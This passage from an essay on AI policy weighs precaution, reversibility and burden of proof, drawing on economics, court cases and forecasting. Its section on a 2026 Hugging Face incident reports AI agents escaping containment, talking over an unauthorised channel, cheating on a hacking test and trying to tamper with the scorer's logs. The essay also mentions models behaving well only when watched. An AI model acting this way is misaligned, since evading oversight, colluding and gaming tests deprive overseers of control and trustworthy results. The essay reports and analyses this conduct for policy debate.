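Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that an optimist should slow down when adoption is irreversible, but they disagree about whether society would learn anything by waiting. The answer probably depends on the harm. Before a company releases a model, testers can find out whether it helps people attack computer networks. They can't easily find out how chatbots will change education, because teachers and students will adapt in ways that no laboratory can reproduce. Gans points out that AI might first discourage students by making assessment harder, and later help them through personal tuition. Acemoglu and Lensman admit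 that early adoption could teach society more or increase the risk, and leave both possibilities to later research.

Superintelligence fits neither model well. In both, damage depends on how widely people have adopted the technology, so a system that nobody has adopted is harmless. But a superintelligent system could escape from the company that trained it before it had any customers. And if AI caused an extinction, nobody would be left to use what Gans's society had learned by trying it. Gans is mainly concerned with unemployment, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, for which his assumptions are much more reasonable.

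Ball may be right that researchers have to build large parts of a superintelligence before they can judge its safety, but they could then study it for some time before deploying it. This is why the delay in Bostrom's model usually comes between building and deployment. Such a delay has option value only if the system stays contained while researchers study it.

### Plans that are hard to undo

A halt can also create commitments that are hard to reverse. Gollier and colleagues cite the economist Charles Kolstad, who observed that a society may invest in pollution control, then learn that the pollution was fairly harmless and be unable to recover its money. In Kolstad's model, this makes early precautions a mistake. An AI treaty's monitored buildings and trained inspectors would be similar investments. Research teams might also break up during a long halt and be hard to reassemble.

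In the worked example, waiting was worth 5.4 because the government allowed a safe system as soon as it had the evidence. Suppose there is some chance that it would keep the ban anyway, perhaps because its officials had come to depend on it. If a permanent ban only loses the benefits of AI, waiting remains better than deploying now unless that chance is above about 44%. If a permanent ban instead meant a loss of 60, as it might if it brought permanent tyranny, a chance of about 4% would be enough to make waiting worse.

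Economists define precaution differently. Courbage, Rey and Treich's *Prevention and precaution* defines it as a prudent and temporary activity, whereas Martimort and Guillouet's *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle* models it as a cap that nobody can adjust for a fixed period. A fixed cap gives up some option value because the government couldn't respond to good news. It might still be worthwhile if the government expected its successors, or its own ministers under pressure from industry, to give way too easily. Scher and colleagues want a halt that lasts until researchers meet demanding conditions, which is closer to the cap than to the temporary measure.

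*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James Scott, examines what happens when states commit to large designs too soon. It describes how German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first generation grew very well, but the second grew badly, partly because the foresters had removed the variety of plants and animals that kept the soil fertile. By then, much of the old forest was gone. Scott advised planners to take small steps, prefer measures they can easily reverse, and expect surprises.

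His advice counts against both a worldwide treaty that governments introduce all at once and the hurried development of superintelligence. It is harder to follow with superintelligence, because even a small step may carry a large risk. Suppose only deployment reveals whether the system in the worked example is harmful, and the government begins with a tenth of the economy. If the harm is proportional to the size of the trial, this plan is worth about 5.2, nearly as much as learning the truth from research. If even a small trial could cause the whole loss of 60, the plan is worth about −0.2. That is worse than deploying everywhere at once, which is worth 3, because the trial carries the same risk for a smaller gain.

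David Collingridge described a related problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know which changes they will want. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it and changing it is expensive. For example, early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought that one of the worst problems with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. It could hardly have planned for suburbs where people need to drive.

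Regulation has the same problem. Governments that designed an AI treaty now would know little about the systems it was meant to control, and by the time its faults became obvious, the agencies and companies that ran it would have reasons to keep it. The dilemma therefore doesn't favour early control or late control in general. Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people can correct easily after they discover a mistake.

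Gans suggests doing this without restricting anybody, by having governments pay researchers to develop several kinds of AI, including kinds that companies are neglecting. A safer alternative would then exist if the leading kind turned out to be dangerous. In nuclear power, by contrast, military requirements shaped early decisions, and the industry then found it hard to switch to designs that might have been safer or more efficient.

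### Building the capacity to act

Winter and Bullock propose a broader version of this policy, which they call radical optionality. They assume that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that governments will eventually have to oversee it and need years to prepare. They therefore argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now, but spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on becoming able to regulate well. They consider this spending worthwhile even if a given measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing.

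Most of Winter and Bullock's measures would give governments better information. Companies would report on their most advanced models, employees could warn officials about dangers without losing their jobs, and agencies would hire experts to run the government's own tests of models. These measures would place little burden on companies. An abandoned American rule, for example, would have required about five companies to email a government office every few months. They also want better protection against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a government can't control a system that a rival has already copied.

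They would let regulators update the definitions in AI laws. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, applied to models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for its leading system. Legislators would have needed a new bill to lower the limit, while a regulator could have lowered it much faster. But a regulator with that power could also extend the law to companies that legislators meant to leave alone, and Winter and Bullock say that the cost limit was probably added to an earlier draft to reassure such companies.

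Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning to deregulation. In 2025 the US Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. They thought the moratorium unwise because Congress passes few laws, only 27 in 2023, and probably would not have repealed it or replaced the state laws with federal ones. A decentralist who warns that regulation is hard to undo should also worry that a ban on regulation would be hard to undo.

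Their case for gathering information is strong, because waiting has value only if somebody learns something in the meantime. Planners and decentralists could both support gathering it. Scher and colleagues would need inspectors and testers to enforce a halt, and Ball already supports SB 53, which requires companies to publish their safety policies.

But radical optionality doesn't keep every option open, because development continues while governments prepare, and that makes a halt harder to enforce. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation a training run needs by two-thirds each year, the same run will need about 1/240 as much in five years, and inspectors would have to find much smaller groups of chips. A planner can fairly object that preparing first gives up some of the option to stop. Winter and Bullock might answer that a halt in democratic countries wouldn't help much, because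 they expect authoritarian states to continue development.

Timing is another weakness. Governments would act once it became clear that regulation was needed, but a catastrophe might come without a clear warning. It would help to write rules in advance that take effect when a specified event occurs, as the paper suggests, but governments would still have to choose events that happen early enough.

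Winter and Bullock also admit that agencies with new abilities may look for reasons to use them, and they rely on elected politicians to prevent this. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. They say the American government seems to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet a government might need much the same powers to stop a dangerous system quickly. Leaving them out makes the proposal safer, but a government could then have excellent information about an emergency and no legal way to end it.

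### Irreversible or merely costly

People on both sides tend to call the commitments they dislike irreversible. Every delay is irreversible in the trivial sense that nobody can get the time back, and so is every data centre, because its owner can't fully recover the money spent on it. Arguments about option value deserve most weight where nobody could correct a mistake without unacceptable expense or harm.

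| Commitment | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|
| Training a dangerous model and keeping it locked up | Yes, by deleting it, unless somebody has copied it or it has escaped |
| Publishing the weights of a dangerous model | No, because nobody can recall every copy |
| Relying on AI throughout the economy | Yes, but at a cost that rises as people lose the old skills |
| Letting one company dominate AI | Yes, while governments remain more powerful than the company |
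| Halting training for some years | Mostly, though not for people who die before the benefits arrive |
| Giving inspectors wide powers of surveillance | Yes, while voters and courts can still remove them |
| Attacking another country's data centre | No, if the attack starts a nuclear war |

Extinction cannot be undone, which is why Taleb and his co-authors would treat it differently from other losses. A halt is mostly reversible. If it proves to be a mistake, companies can resume training, though they will have lost time and perhaps some staff. This difference favours the planner, but not every method of enforcing a halt is as easy to reverse as the halt itself.

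Surveillance powers and monopolies can usually be undone, but with difficulty. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 as a wartime measure and kept them until 1952, more than six years after the war ended. Standard Oil controlled most American oil refining by about 1880, and the Supreme Court didn't order its break-up until 1911. Both corrections were late, but they were possible because the courts and voters who wanted them still had the power to bring them about.

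Advanced AI could make a monopoly or inspection system permanent, even if it could have been dismantled, with difficulty, a few years earlier. A company that controlled the only superintelligent system might be able to ignore a court, and a government that controlled it might be able to ignore an election. So a planner who wants a single supervised project has to explain who could take the system away from its supervisors, and a decentralist has to explain what would stop the winner of a commercial race from gaining the same control.

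Governments could make a treaty easier to reverse by limiting inspections to large groups of chips and by letting the inspectors' powers expire every few years unless legislatures renewed them. But if a legislature was slow to act, a halt could end overnight and cause the sudden jump in capability that Belrose fears. The treaty could avoid this by raising its limits on training in stages after the powers expired.

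## The quality of the evidence on each side

Ball's 0.01% and Tegmark's 90% are estimates of how likely a disaster is, and neither number shows how much evidence it is based on. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim, given the available evidence, from the weight of that evidence, meaning how much of it there is.

Suppose an engineer has tested two kinds of valve. One failed in 1 of 10 tests and the other in 100 of 1,000, so she estimates a 10% failure rate for both. She then tests each kind ten more times, and each fails five times. Her estimate for the first rises to 6 in 20, or 30%, while her estimate for the second rises only to 105 in 1,010, or about 10.4%.

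If she had to install a valve before running those extra tests, the two would be equally good bets. The difference in the weight of evidence matters because she can learn more. Ten more tests of the first valve could easily change her choice, so they are worth running, while ten more of the second would change very little. Thin evidence is therefore a reason to look for more, and to wait for it if waiting does little harm, but not to move the estimate in either direction. A planner who argues that superintelligence is probably dangerous because we know almost nothing about it makes the same mistake as a decentralist who concludes from the same ignorance that it is probably fine.

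### When the argument may be wrong

Very low estimates of risk need a further check. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The reader wants to know the chance overall, which is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

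Here X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also calculate that hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though patients' lives depend on getting it right.

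A calculation can also give the wrong answer because of a false assumption, even if the arithmetic is correct. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released about 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. One physicist put the probability below 10^-40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that a number this small has little meaning when the chance of a mistake in the estimate is so much larger. But physicists also argue, separately, that cosmic rays have struck planets and stars at comparable energies for billions of years without destroying them. Independent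 arguments make the case for safety much stronger, because a disaster becomes likely only if all of them are flawed.

No comparable natural experiment exists for superintelligence. Suppose a company argues that its new system carries a 0.01% risk of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that its argument is flawed, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if so. The overall risk is about 0.5%, some 50 times what the company claimed. If the company had claimed that there was no risk at all, the overall risk would still be about 0.5%. A second argument for the 0.01% figure, equally reliable and fully independent, would lower the overall risk to about 0.06%. But independence is hard to achieve here. For example, testing a model before release and monitoring it afterwards could both fail if the model behaves well whenever it detects that people are watching.

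Most of the 0.5% comes from the assumed 5%, which is what planners and decentralists disagree about. Someone who thinks AI would be harmless even without the company's safeguards could replace 5% with 0.01%, and the overall risk would stay at 0.01%. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but it does mean that someone who cites a tiny risk has to defend that number and also say how reliable their argument is and how dangerous the system would be if the argument failed.

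Very high estimates need the opposite correction. If Tegmark's 90% came from an argument with a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk were only 20% if it was flawed, the overall risk would be 76%. Claims that regulation is safe need correcting too. A treaty's designers might argue that their inspection system adds only a 0.01% risk of permanent tyranny, but governments have abused emergency powers often enough that the risk may not be small if the argument is flawed.

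### The record of false alarms

Both sides also argue from history. Planners cite asbestos and leaded petrol, where governments ignored warnings that turned out to be right. Decentralists reply that people remember those cases and forget the scares that came to nothing.

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a collection of cases in which precautions came too late. Its editors asked industry representatives for cases in which precautions had proved unnecessary, and reported that no suitable examples emerged. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for such cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, and Hansen and Tickner later described the results in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the agency's second volume.

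The study collected 88 alleged false alarms from books, articles, websites and interviews, then checked what scientific panels had concluded about each. It counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
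| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| People raised an alarm, but no government regulated | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would have created another one | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced and should not stop governments from taking warranted precautions. But their method puts a burden of proof on anyone who calls an alarm false, because it doesn't count unsettled cases as false alarms. Among the 32 cases where they decided the risk was real or imaginary, 4 were false alarms, or about 13%. If every unsettled case were also a false alarm, the figure would be 36 of 64, or 56%. We can't tell from the study where in that range the true rate lies.

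In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) complains that researchers who had studied regulatory false alarms classed many highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' cautious assumptions about exposure as measurements. The 28 risks they classed as real include the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which most food regulators consider safe in normal amounts. The researchers admit that others might sort the cases somewhat differently, but remain confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

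The way they found their cases creates a different problem. Most came from a few writers who wanted to expose over-regulation. These writers' lists included acid rain, damage to the ozone layer, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, which reflects badly on their judgement but doesn't show how often precautionary rules are mistaken. Finding that out would require checking each rule in a representative sample.

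Even a representative sample would probably miss some false alarms, because a ban can hide the evidence that it was a mistake. If a regulator rejects a good drug, nobody can identify the patients who would have recovered, and the company may stop studying the drug. The mistake of approving a dangerous drug is usually easier to detect because doctors see the injuries, but some missed dangers are hard to see, particularly when a disease takes decades to appear.

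Only one of the four accepted false alarms, the American reluctance to allow food irradiation, involved holding back a new technology for long. Products containing saccharin only had to carry a warning label. In another case, the US Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra maize in 1971 because it wrongly expected a plant disease to devastate the crop again.

The last case was a vaccination campaign. In 1976, after swine flu infected soldiers at an army base and one died, President Ford decided to vaccinate all Americans. Experts told him it was better to be safe than sorry. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the campaign after about 40 million vaccinations because the vaccine seemed to increase the risk of a rare neurological disease. One adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but his committee never properly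 discussed the idea. Some officials reasonably worried that distribution would then take too long, but that concern should have been debated openly.

These four cases are too few, and mostly too mild, to show how much harm a mistaken halt to AI would do. Hansen and Tickner denied that another case on the list, the American halt to building nuclear plants, was a false alarm, partly because nuclear power was expensive and produced dangerous waste. But later research in Japan suggests that giving up nuclear power can be deadly.

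### Japan's nuclear shutdown

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors within 14 months and burned more imported fossil fuel instead. Electricity prices rose, by as much as 38% in the Tokyo region. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how many people died because they could afford less heating.

Researchers used monthly data from Japan's 21 largest cities between 2007 and 2014 to study the effects of electricity prices. Prices rose most in some regions that had depended heavily on nuclear power, and regulators rather than local demand determined when they changed, so the researchers could compare responses across regions. A 10% price rise reduced electricity use by about 3% and increased the number of deaths associated with temperatures below freezing. The researchers estimated that higher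 prices caused 320 deaths a year in these cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean over 4,500 deaths over the same period.

The evacuation around Fukushima killed about 1,232 people, and radiation may eventually kill 130, according to one projection. Neidell and colleagues concluded that the shutdown probably killed more people than the accident.

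The figure of 4,500 deaths is less certain than the finding that some people died. To calculate it, the researchers assumed that small towns have the same climate as the big cities and that their residents respond to prices in the same way. Part of the price rise came from higher oil prices, which the shutdown did not cause. Cold weather increased deaths at temperatures of up to 4°C, but the researchers found a clear effect of prices only below 0°C.

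Comparing the shutdown with the accident is also the wrong way to judge the decision, because the accident had already happened and closing the reactors could only prevent future ones. If another accident would have killed about as many people as Fukushima, the shutdown would have needed to prevent more than three of them in four years to prevent as many deaths as it caused. If another accident might have killed 100,000, a 4.5% chance of one in those four years would have been enough. Both accident rates seem much too high, so the shutdown still looks like a mistake if the estimate that it caused 4,500 deaths is roughly right. The abstract of the later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), still reports the deaths in cold weather but drops the comparison with the accident.

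Most of the deaths the researchers attributed to the accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. The evacuation presumably prevented some radiation illness, but moving frail people out of hospitals and nursing homes was dangerous too.

*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that deaths also rose after the Japanese government responded to the power shortage by urging people to save electricity. They rose especially on very hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. This makes it more likely that the shutdown was deadly overall, though it doesn't confirm the estimate for cold weather.

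A ban on superintelligence would not take away anything that people already use to stay alive. But anyone who died waiting for a treatment the ban had delayed would be as hard to identify as the people who died in cold Japanese homes, so governments would probably undercount such deaths.

### Planning disasters

Decentralists can cite larger failures, many of them from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. Besides German forestry, Scott describes Tanzania in the 1970s, where the government moved at least five million people, often by force, into planned villages. Officials laid out the villages in neat rows near roads, far from the fields whose soil and rainfall the farmers understood, and food production suffered badly.

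Scott chose these cases because they failed. His subtitle is *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, and readers cannot infer from such a collection how often large plans fail. A fair sample would also include the eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization certified in 1980, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

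Scott's explanation of the failures is more useful than their number. He thought the worst disasters occurred when a state wanted to reorganise nature and society, had great confidence in its scientific expertise, was willing to use force, and faced a public too weak to resist. A halt to large training runs lacks the first condition, because it forbids something a few companies do, and inspectors would not need to understand how millions of people live. In this respect it is closer to the Montreal Protocol, which also dealt with a small number of producers. But those producers could switch to substitutes and had no great military reason to cheat, and a treaty on superintelligence would have neither advantage.

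A single supervised project to build superintelligence and decide how the world will use it has much more in common with Scott's cases, and arguably a private company with the same ambition does too. Scott said that large-scale capitalism also imposes uniformity and simplification, and he did not regard his book as a defence of unrestricted markets. The record of planning disasters is therefore evidence against any plan, government or corporate, to reorganise society quickly with a technology that nobody understands.

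### The Hugging Face attack

Historical analogies are weak evidence about AI, and until recently there was little direct evidence to replace them. Some emerged in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible.

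*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. About 1,200 agents (copies of AI models working on their own) ran in separate test environments but communicated through a shared channel that nobody had authorised. Within four hours they found a way to cheat throughout a hacking test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheat, including by trying to tamper with its logs.

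Planners see this as a small version of what they fear. The agents pursued an aim that their makers had not intended, cooperated to achieve it, and escaped their makers' containment. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had appeared more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

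A decentralist can interpret the same facts differently. OpenAI had asked its models to hack and had reduced their safeguards for the purpose, so it is not very surprising that they hacked the wrong target. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Nobody died, and the company published what went wrong, so other developers can fix similar faults. A secret government project might have had the same accident and told no one.

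How much the attack should change someone's estimate depends on how likely such an attack was under each view. Suppose an incident like this had a 90% chance of happening by now if superintelligence will be uncontrollable, and a 60% chance if people will manage to control it. Someone who began with a 10% probability that it will be uncontrollable should then raise that probability to about 14%. The incident supports the planner's case, but someone who already expected clumsy accidents on the way to safe AI has no reason to change their mind completely.

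The attack is much stronger evidence for two narrower claims, that a leading company could not reliably contain its own agents and that it overlooked the signs of this failure. Ball relies partly on his belief that companies would not release a model that seemed able to overthrow a government. Even if he is right, caution about releases would not have prevented this attack, because OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible for it.

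The attempt to deceive the scoring system may matter most for the burden of proof, because an AI system, unlike a chemical being tested for toxicity, can sometimes interfere with its own safety test. If a developer has to prove safety with test results, it also has to show that the model didn't manipulate them.

People can also apply different standards to tests depending on whether they like the results. Van Zwanenberg, Millstone and Ortolani (2025), in *Asymmetric evaluations of scientific evidence indicating harm*, examine four cases in which American and European regulators assessed chemicals in food, to see whether the regulators scrutinised evidence of harm differently from evidence of safety. Both sides of the AI debate could easily apply such a double standard. A decentralist might dismiss a test in which a model misbehaved as artificial, but accept an equally artificial test in which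 it behaved well. A planner might treat misbehaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof that the model was hiding its intentions, so no test could count in favour of safety. Both sides should state before a test what result would change their minds.

### What the forecasts show

Surveys show that concern about extinction is widespread among AI researchers, but they are weak evidence of how large the risk is. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The typical answer was 5% or 10%. However, researchers who build AI systems have not shown particular skill at predicting how those systems will affect the world.

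In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that brought together experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The two groups had months to exchange arguments and could earn money for doing it well, but their estimates hardly converged.

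Three years later the institute checked some of the short-range predictions. The median superforecaster had expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. AI reached it in 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, which is a reason to trust their reassuring figure a little less. But the people who did best on short-range questions were not clearly more or less worried about extinction than the others, so we can't use short-range accuracy to decide which long-range estimate to believe.

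Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They say forecasters can estimate a risk from the frequency of similar past events, from a well-tested theory, or from personal judgement. Extinction by AI has no similar past events, and there is no theory for it like the one astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. That leaves judgement, and nobody can check how good people are at judging very rare events. If a hundred independent disasters each had a 1% chance of happening, there would be a 37% chance that none of them happened, so a forecaster who gave each a 0.01% chance could easily look better than one who gave the correct figure.

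Critics are right that these risk estimates can't support precise calculations. Nobody knows enough to say that a treaty is justified because the risk is 7% rather than 5%. But a government can't avoid the decision by ignoring bad estimates, because letting training continue is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point with the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned against launching it in January 1986, though they too lacked large statistical trials. The paper argues that the probabilities people need for managing risks are often rough and contested, and that people have to use them anyway when doing nothing is one of the options.

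Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good objection to a government closing laboratories because its advisers favour one forecast over another. It is less convincing as a defence of a company whose work might kill people who never agreed to it, since the company's belief that its work is safe is also controversial, and reasonable people reject it.

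### How much evidence policy should wait for

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 30 countries support, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. If governments act early, their rules may prove useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, AI may cause harm first. The 2026 edition still treats this as a central problem for policymakers.

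In 2025 Rishi Bommasani and about 20 other researchers argued in the journal *Science* that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should generate evidence. They want more openness from companies about their safety practices, legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, and better monitoring of harm after release. On this view, a shortage of evidence is partly the result of earlier policy, and governments can correct it.

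In "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that people can demand more evidence as a way of delaying regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies did in the 1980s when they called for more research. They also argue that a high standard of evidence makes governments neglect new or diffuse harms, even if these are worse than the familiar, easily measured harms that meet the standard.

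The tobacco comparison shows that a demand for evidence can be dishonest, but not that it usually is. By the mid-1960s, studies of many thousands of smokers had linked cigarettes to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies were denying evidence that already existed. No such body of evidence exists about superintelligence, so someone who asks for more may sincerely want to know.

Casper and his co-authors list 15 goals for regulation, most of which would help people find and study risks, for instance by making companies document their systems and let outsiders assess them. They don't conclude that governments should ban things on a hunch. Their goals overlap heavily with what Bommasani's group wants. The two papers differ in emphasis, but a government could adopt the main proposals of both without settling whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. It would only have to accept that AI companies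 know things the public has good reason to want to know, which is much easier to show.

What should happen to AI training while the evidence remains unsettled depends partly on what counts as adequate evidence. In *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, the philosopher Shrader-Frechette argues that scientists doing pure research should mainly avoid asserting harms that don't exist, but that avoiding missed harms matters more when people's welfare depends on the answer. A minister who asks researchers whether anyone has shown AI to be dangerous will probably get an answer based on the standard for pure research. She should also ask whether the danger is likely enough to act on.

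Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, warned in July 2026 that politicians may hear "we don't know" as permission to assume whatever suits them. He compares them to officials in a town near a volcano. Some experts say it may erupt within a year and others say ten or more. The officials should prepare an evacuation in case the eruption comes soon and start building lava barriers in case it doesn't, rather than choose the forecast they like best.

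Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world and has at least doubled the speed of science is 2038, but his 80% range runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. He thinks governments pay too little attention to the early dates, and that many people who worry about AI safety are too confident in them. His warning against overconfidence therefore applies to planners too. A planner can't assume that disaster is two years away merely because nobody can rule it out, and then reject every policy that would take five years to work.

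Ord also supports a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers that word to "pause" because development resumes automatically after a pause, while society has to decide to end a moratorium. This puts the burden of proof on developers, which the volcano example doesn't fully support, because a town can prepare for both an early and a late eruption, but a company can't both train a superintelligent system and refrain from training it. Ord adds the premise that anyone who imposes enormous risks on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence. Decentralists could accept that premise and ask the people enforcing the moratorium to meet the same standards.

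The decision to wait also depends on whether better evidence will arrive in time. Ord expects that if progress is gradual, people will see the danger by looking at existing systems instead of extrapolating from them. The Hugging Face attack is consistent with that. But he also warns that if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, five years of progress could happen in one, and the smaller failures that would have prompted the world to act might not happen.

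### When developers control the evidence

Decentralists often point out that nobody has seen an AI system come close to causing a catastrophe. How much this proves depends on whether anybody would have seen it if it had happened. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that tests would detect the danger 80% of the time. If independent testers publish everything they find and report no danger, the probability that the model is dangerous falls to about 2%. Now suppose the company runs the same tests but would publish only a quarter of its worrying results. If it reports no danger, the probability falls only to about 8%, because the company would probably report no danger even if the model were dangerous.

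A company's silence should sometimes count against it. If a good result would be easy to publish and easy for others to check, a company that had one would probably publish it, so outsiders can reasonably suspect that a silent company has bad news. This inference is weaker when the company has other reasons to keep quiet. Details of a model's hacking ability could help criminals, and details of its training could help competitors. A regulator can remove most of these reasons by letting the company report in confidence, and can then treat continued silence as a bad sign.

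In September 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its model Opus 5.5 as "low". The rating is a self-assessment by a company that wanted to sell the model, but it deserves some trust because Anthropic has often published embarrassing results about its own systems. However, two people could agree on "low" with very different probabilities in mind. The rating also covers one existing model, so it is weak evidence about superintelligence. After July, the chance that a leading company has overlooked something in its own systems is clearly not negligible.

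Outside investigators help, though how much depends on their access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July, which OpenAI itself had defined as the relevant period. It adds that, apart from the removals it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. This assurance is valuable, but it can't cover anything the investigators never had the chance to see. Forlini (2026), describing the reports for *Fortune* in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, promised in her headline to list what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed. Some critics objected that OpenAI had set restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. They wanted investigators to have the kind of access that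 American officials have after a plane crash.

Planners also have gaps in their evidence, and companies are not to blame for all of them. Nobody has shown that inspectors could verify a worldwide halt. Ord thinks this proves little so far, because many of the people who call verification impossible have spent less than a day thinking about it. He points to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union needed a way to prove to each other that they had destroyed bombers. They cut up the aircraft and left the pieces in the open, where the other side could see them from above. Two governments could similarly test inspection methods on a few data centres without halting anything. Planners who want others to accept a treaty have good reason to ask for such trials now and to publish the failures along with the successes.

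## A burden that varies with the harm and the evidence

Planners and decentralists could ask who bears the burden of proof for each decision, rather than for AI as a whole. A promising rule is that once a harm is plausible, the party whose mistake would be graver and harder to undo has to prove more. A company would then need very little evidence to give its chatbot a voice, but a great deal to train a system to design its own successors. A government would need little evidence to require quarterly reports, but a great deal to bomb a data centre.

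The rule needs a plausibility threshold to exclude invented disasters. To meet it, someone has to describe how the harm could happen and give some evidence that it could happen that way. The required evidence then rises with the severity of the harm, as in the error-cost rule, and rises further if the harm would be irreversible. Evidence of safety reduces what is left to prove. Both sides can bear a heavy burden at once, since each has to defend its own proposal.

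### Two judgments on shifting the burden

An Australian judge applied something close to this rule in *Telstra v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006). The phone company Telstra wanted to put mobile antennas on a building in a Sydney suburb. The council refused permission after residents said they feared the radiation, and Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales.

The chief judge, Brian Preston, held that the precautionary principle applies only if there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and considerable scientific uncertainty about it. If both conditions hold, the burden of proof shifts to the developer. Officials must assume that the threat is real unless the developer shows that it doesn't exist or is negligible.

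The burden didn't shift in Telstra's case because the first condition wasn't met, and Preston allowed the antennas. Expert evidence showed that the radiation would be far below the limits in the Australian safety standard, so the residents' fear, however sincere, had no adequate scientific basis.

An ordinary new chatbot probably wouldn't meet the first condition either. Superintelligence probably would, because researchers can describe how people might lose control of such a system, the Hugging Face attack gives the worry some basis in experience, and no existing safety standard could show that the worry is groundless.

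Preston also said that a developer who can't disprove the threat doesn't automatically lose. Officials assume the damage will happen and weigh it against the project's benefits. This works for a wetland, since they can assume that a new hospital will damage the wetland and still approve the hospital. It works badly for extinction, because no benefit could outweigh the assumed death of everyone, and a 1% risk has the same effect as certainty. It would be better for officials to assume the highest probability of extinction that the evidence credibly supports, and let the company show that the true figure is lower.

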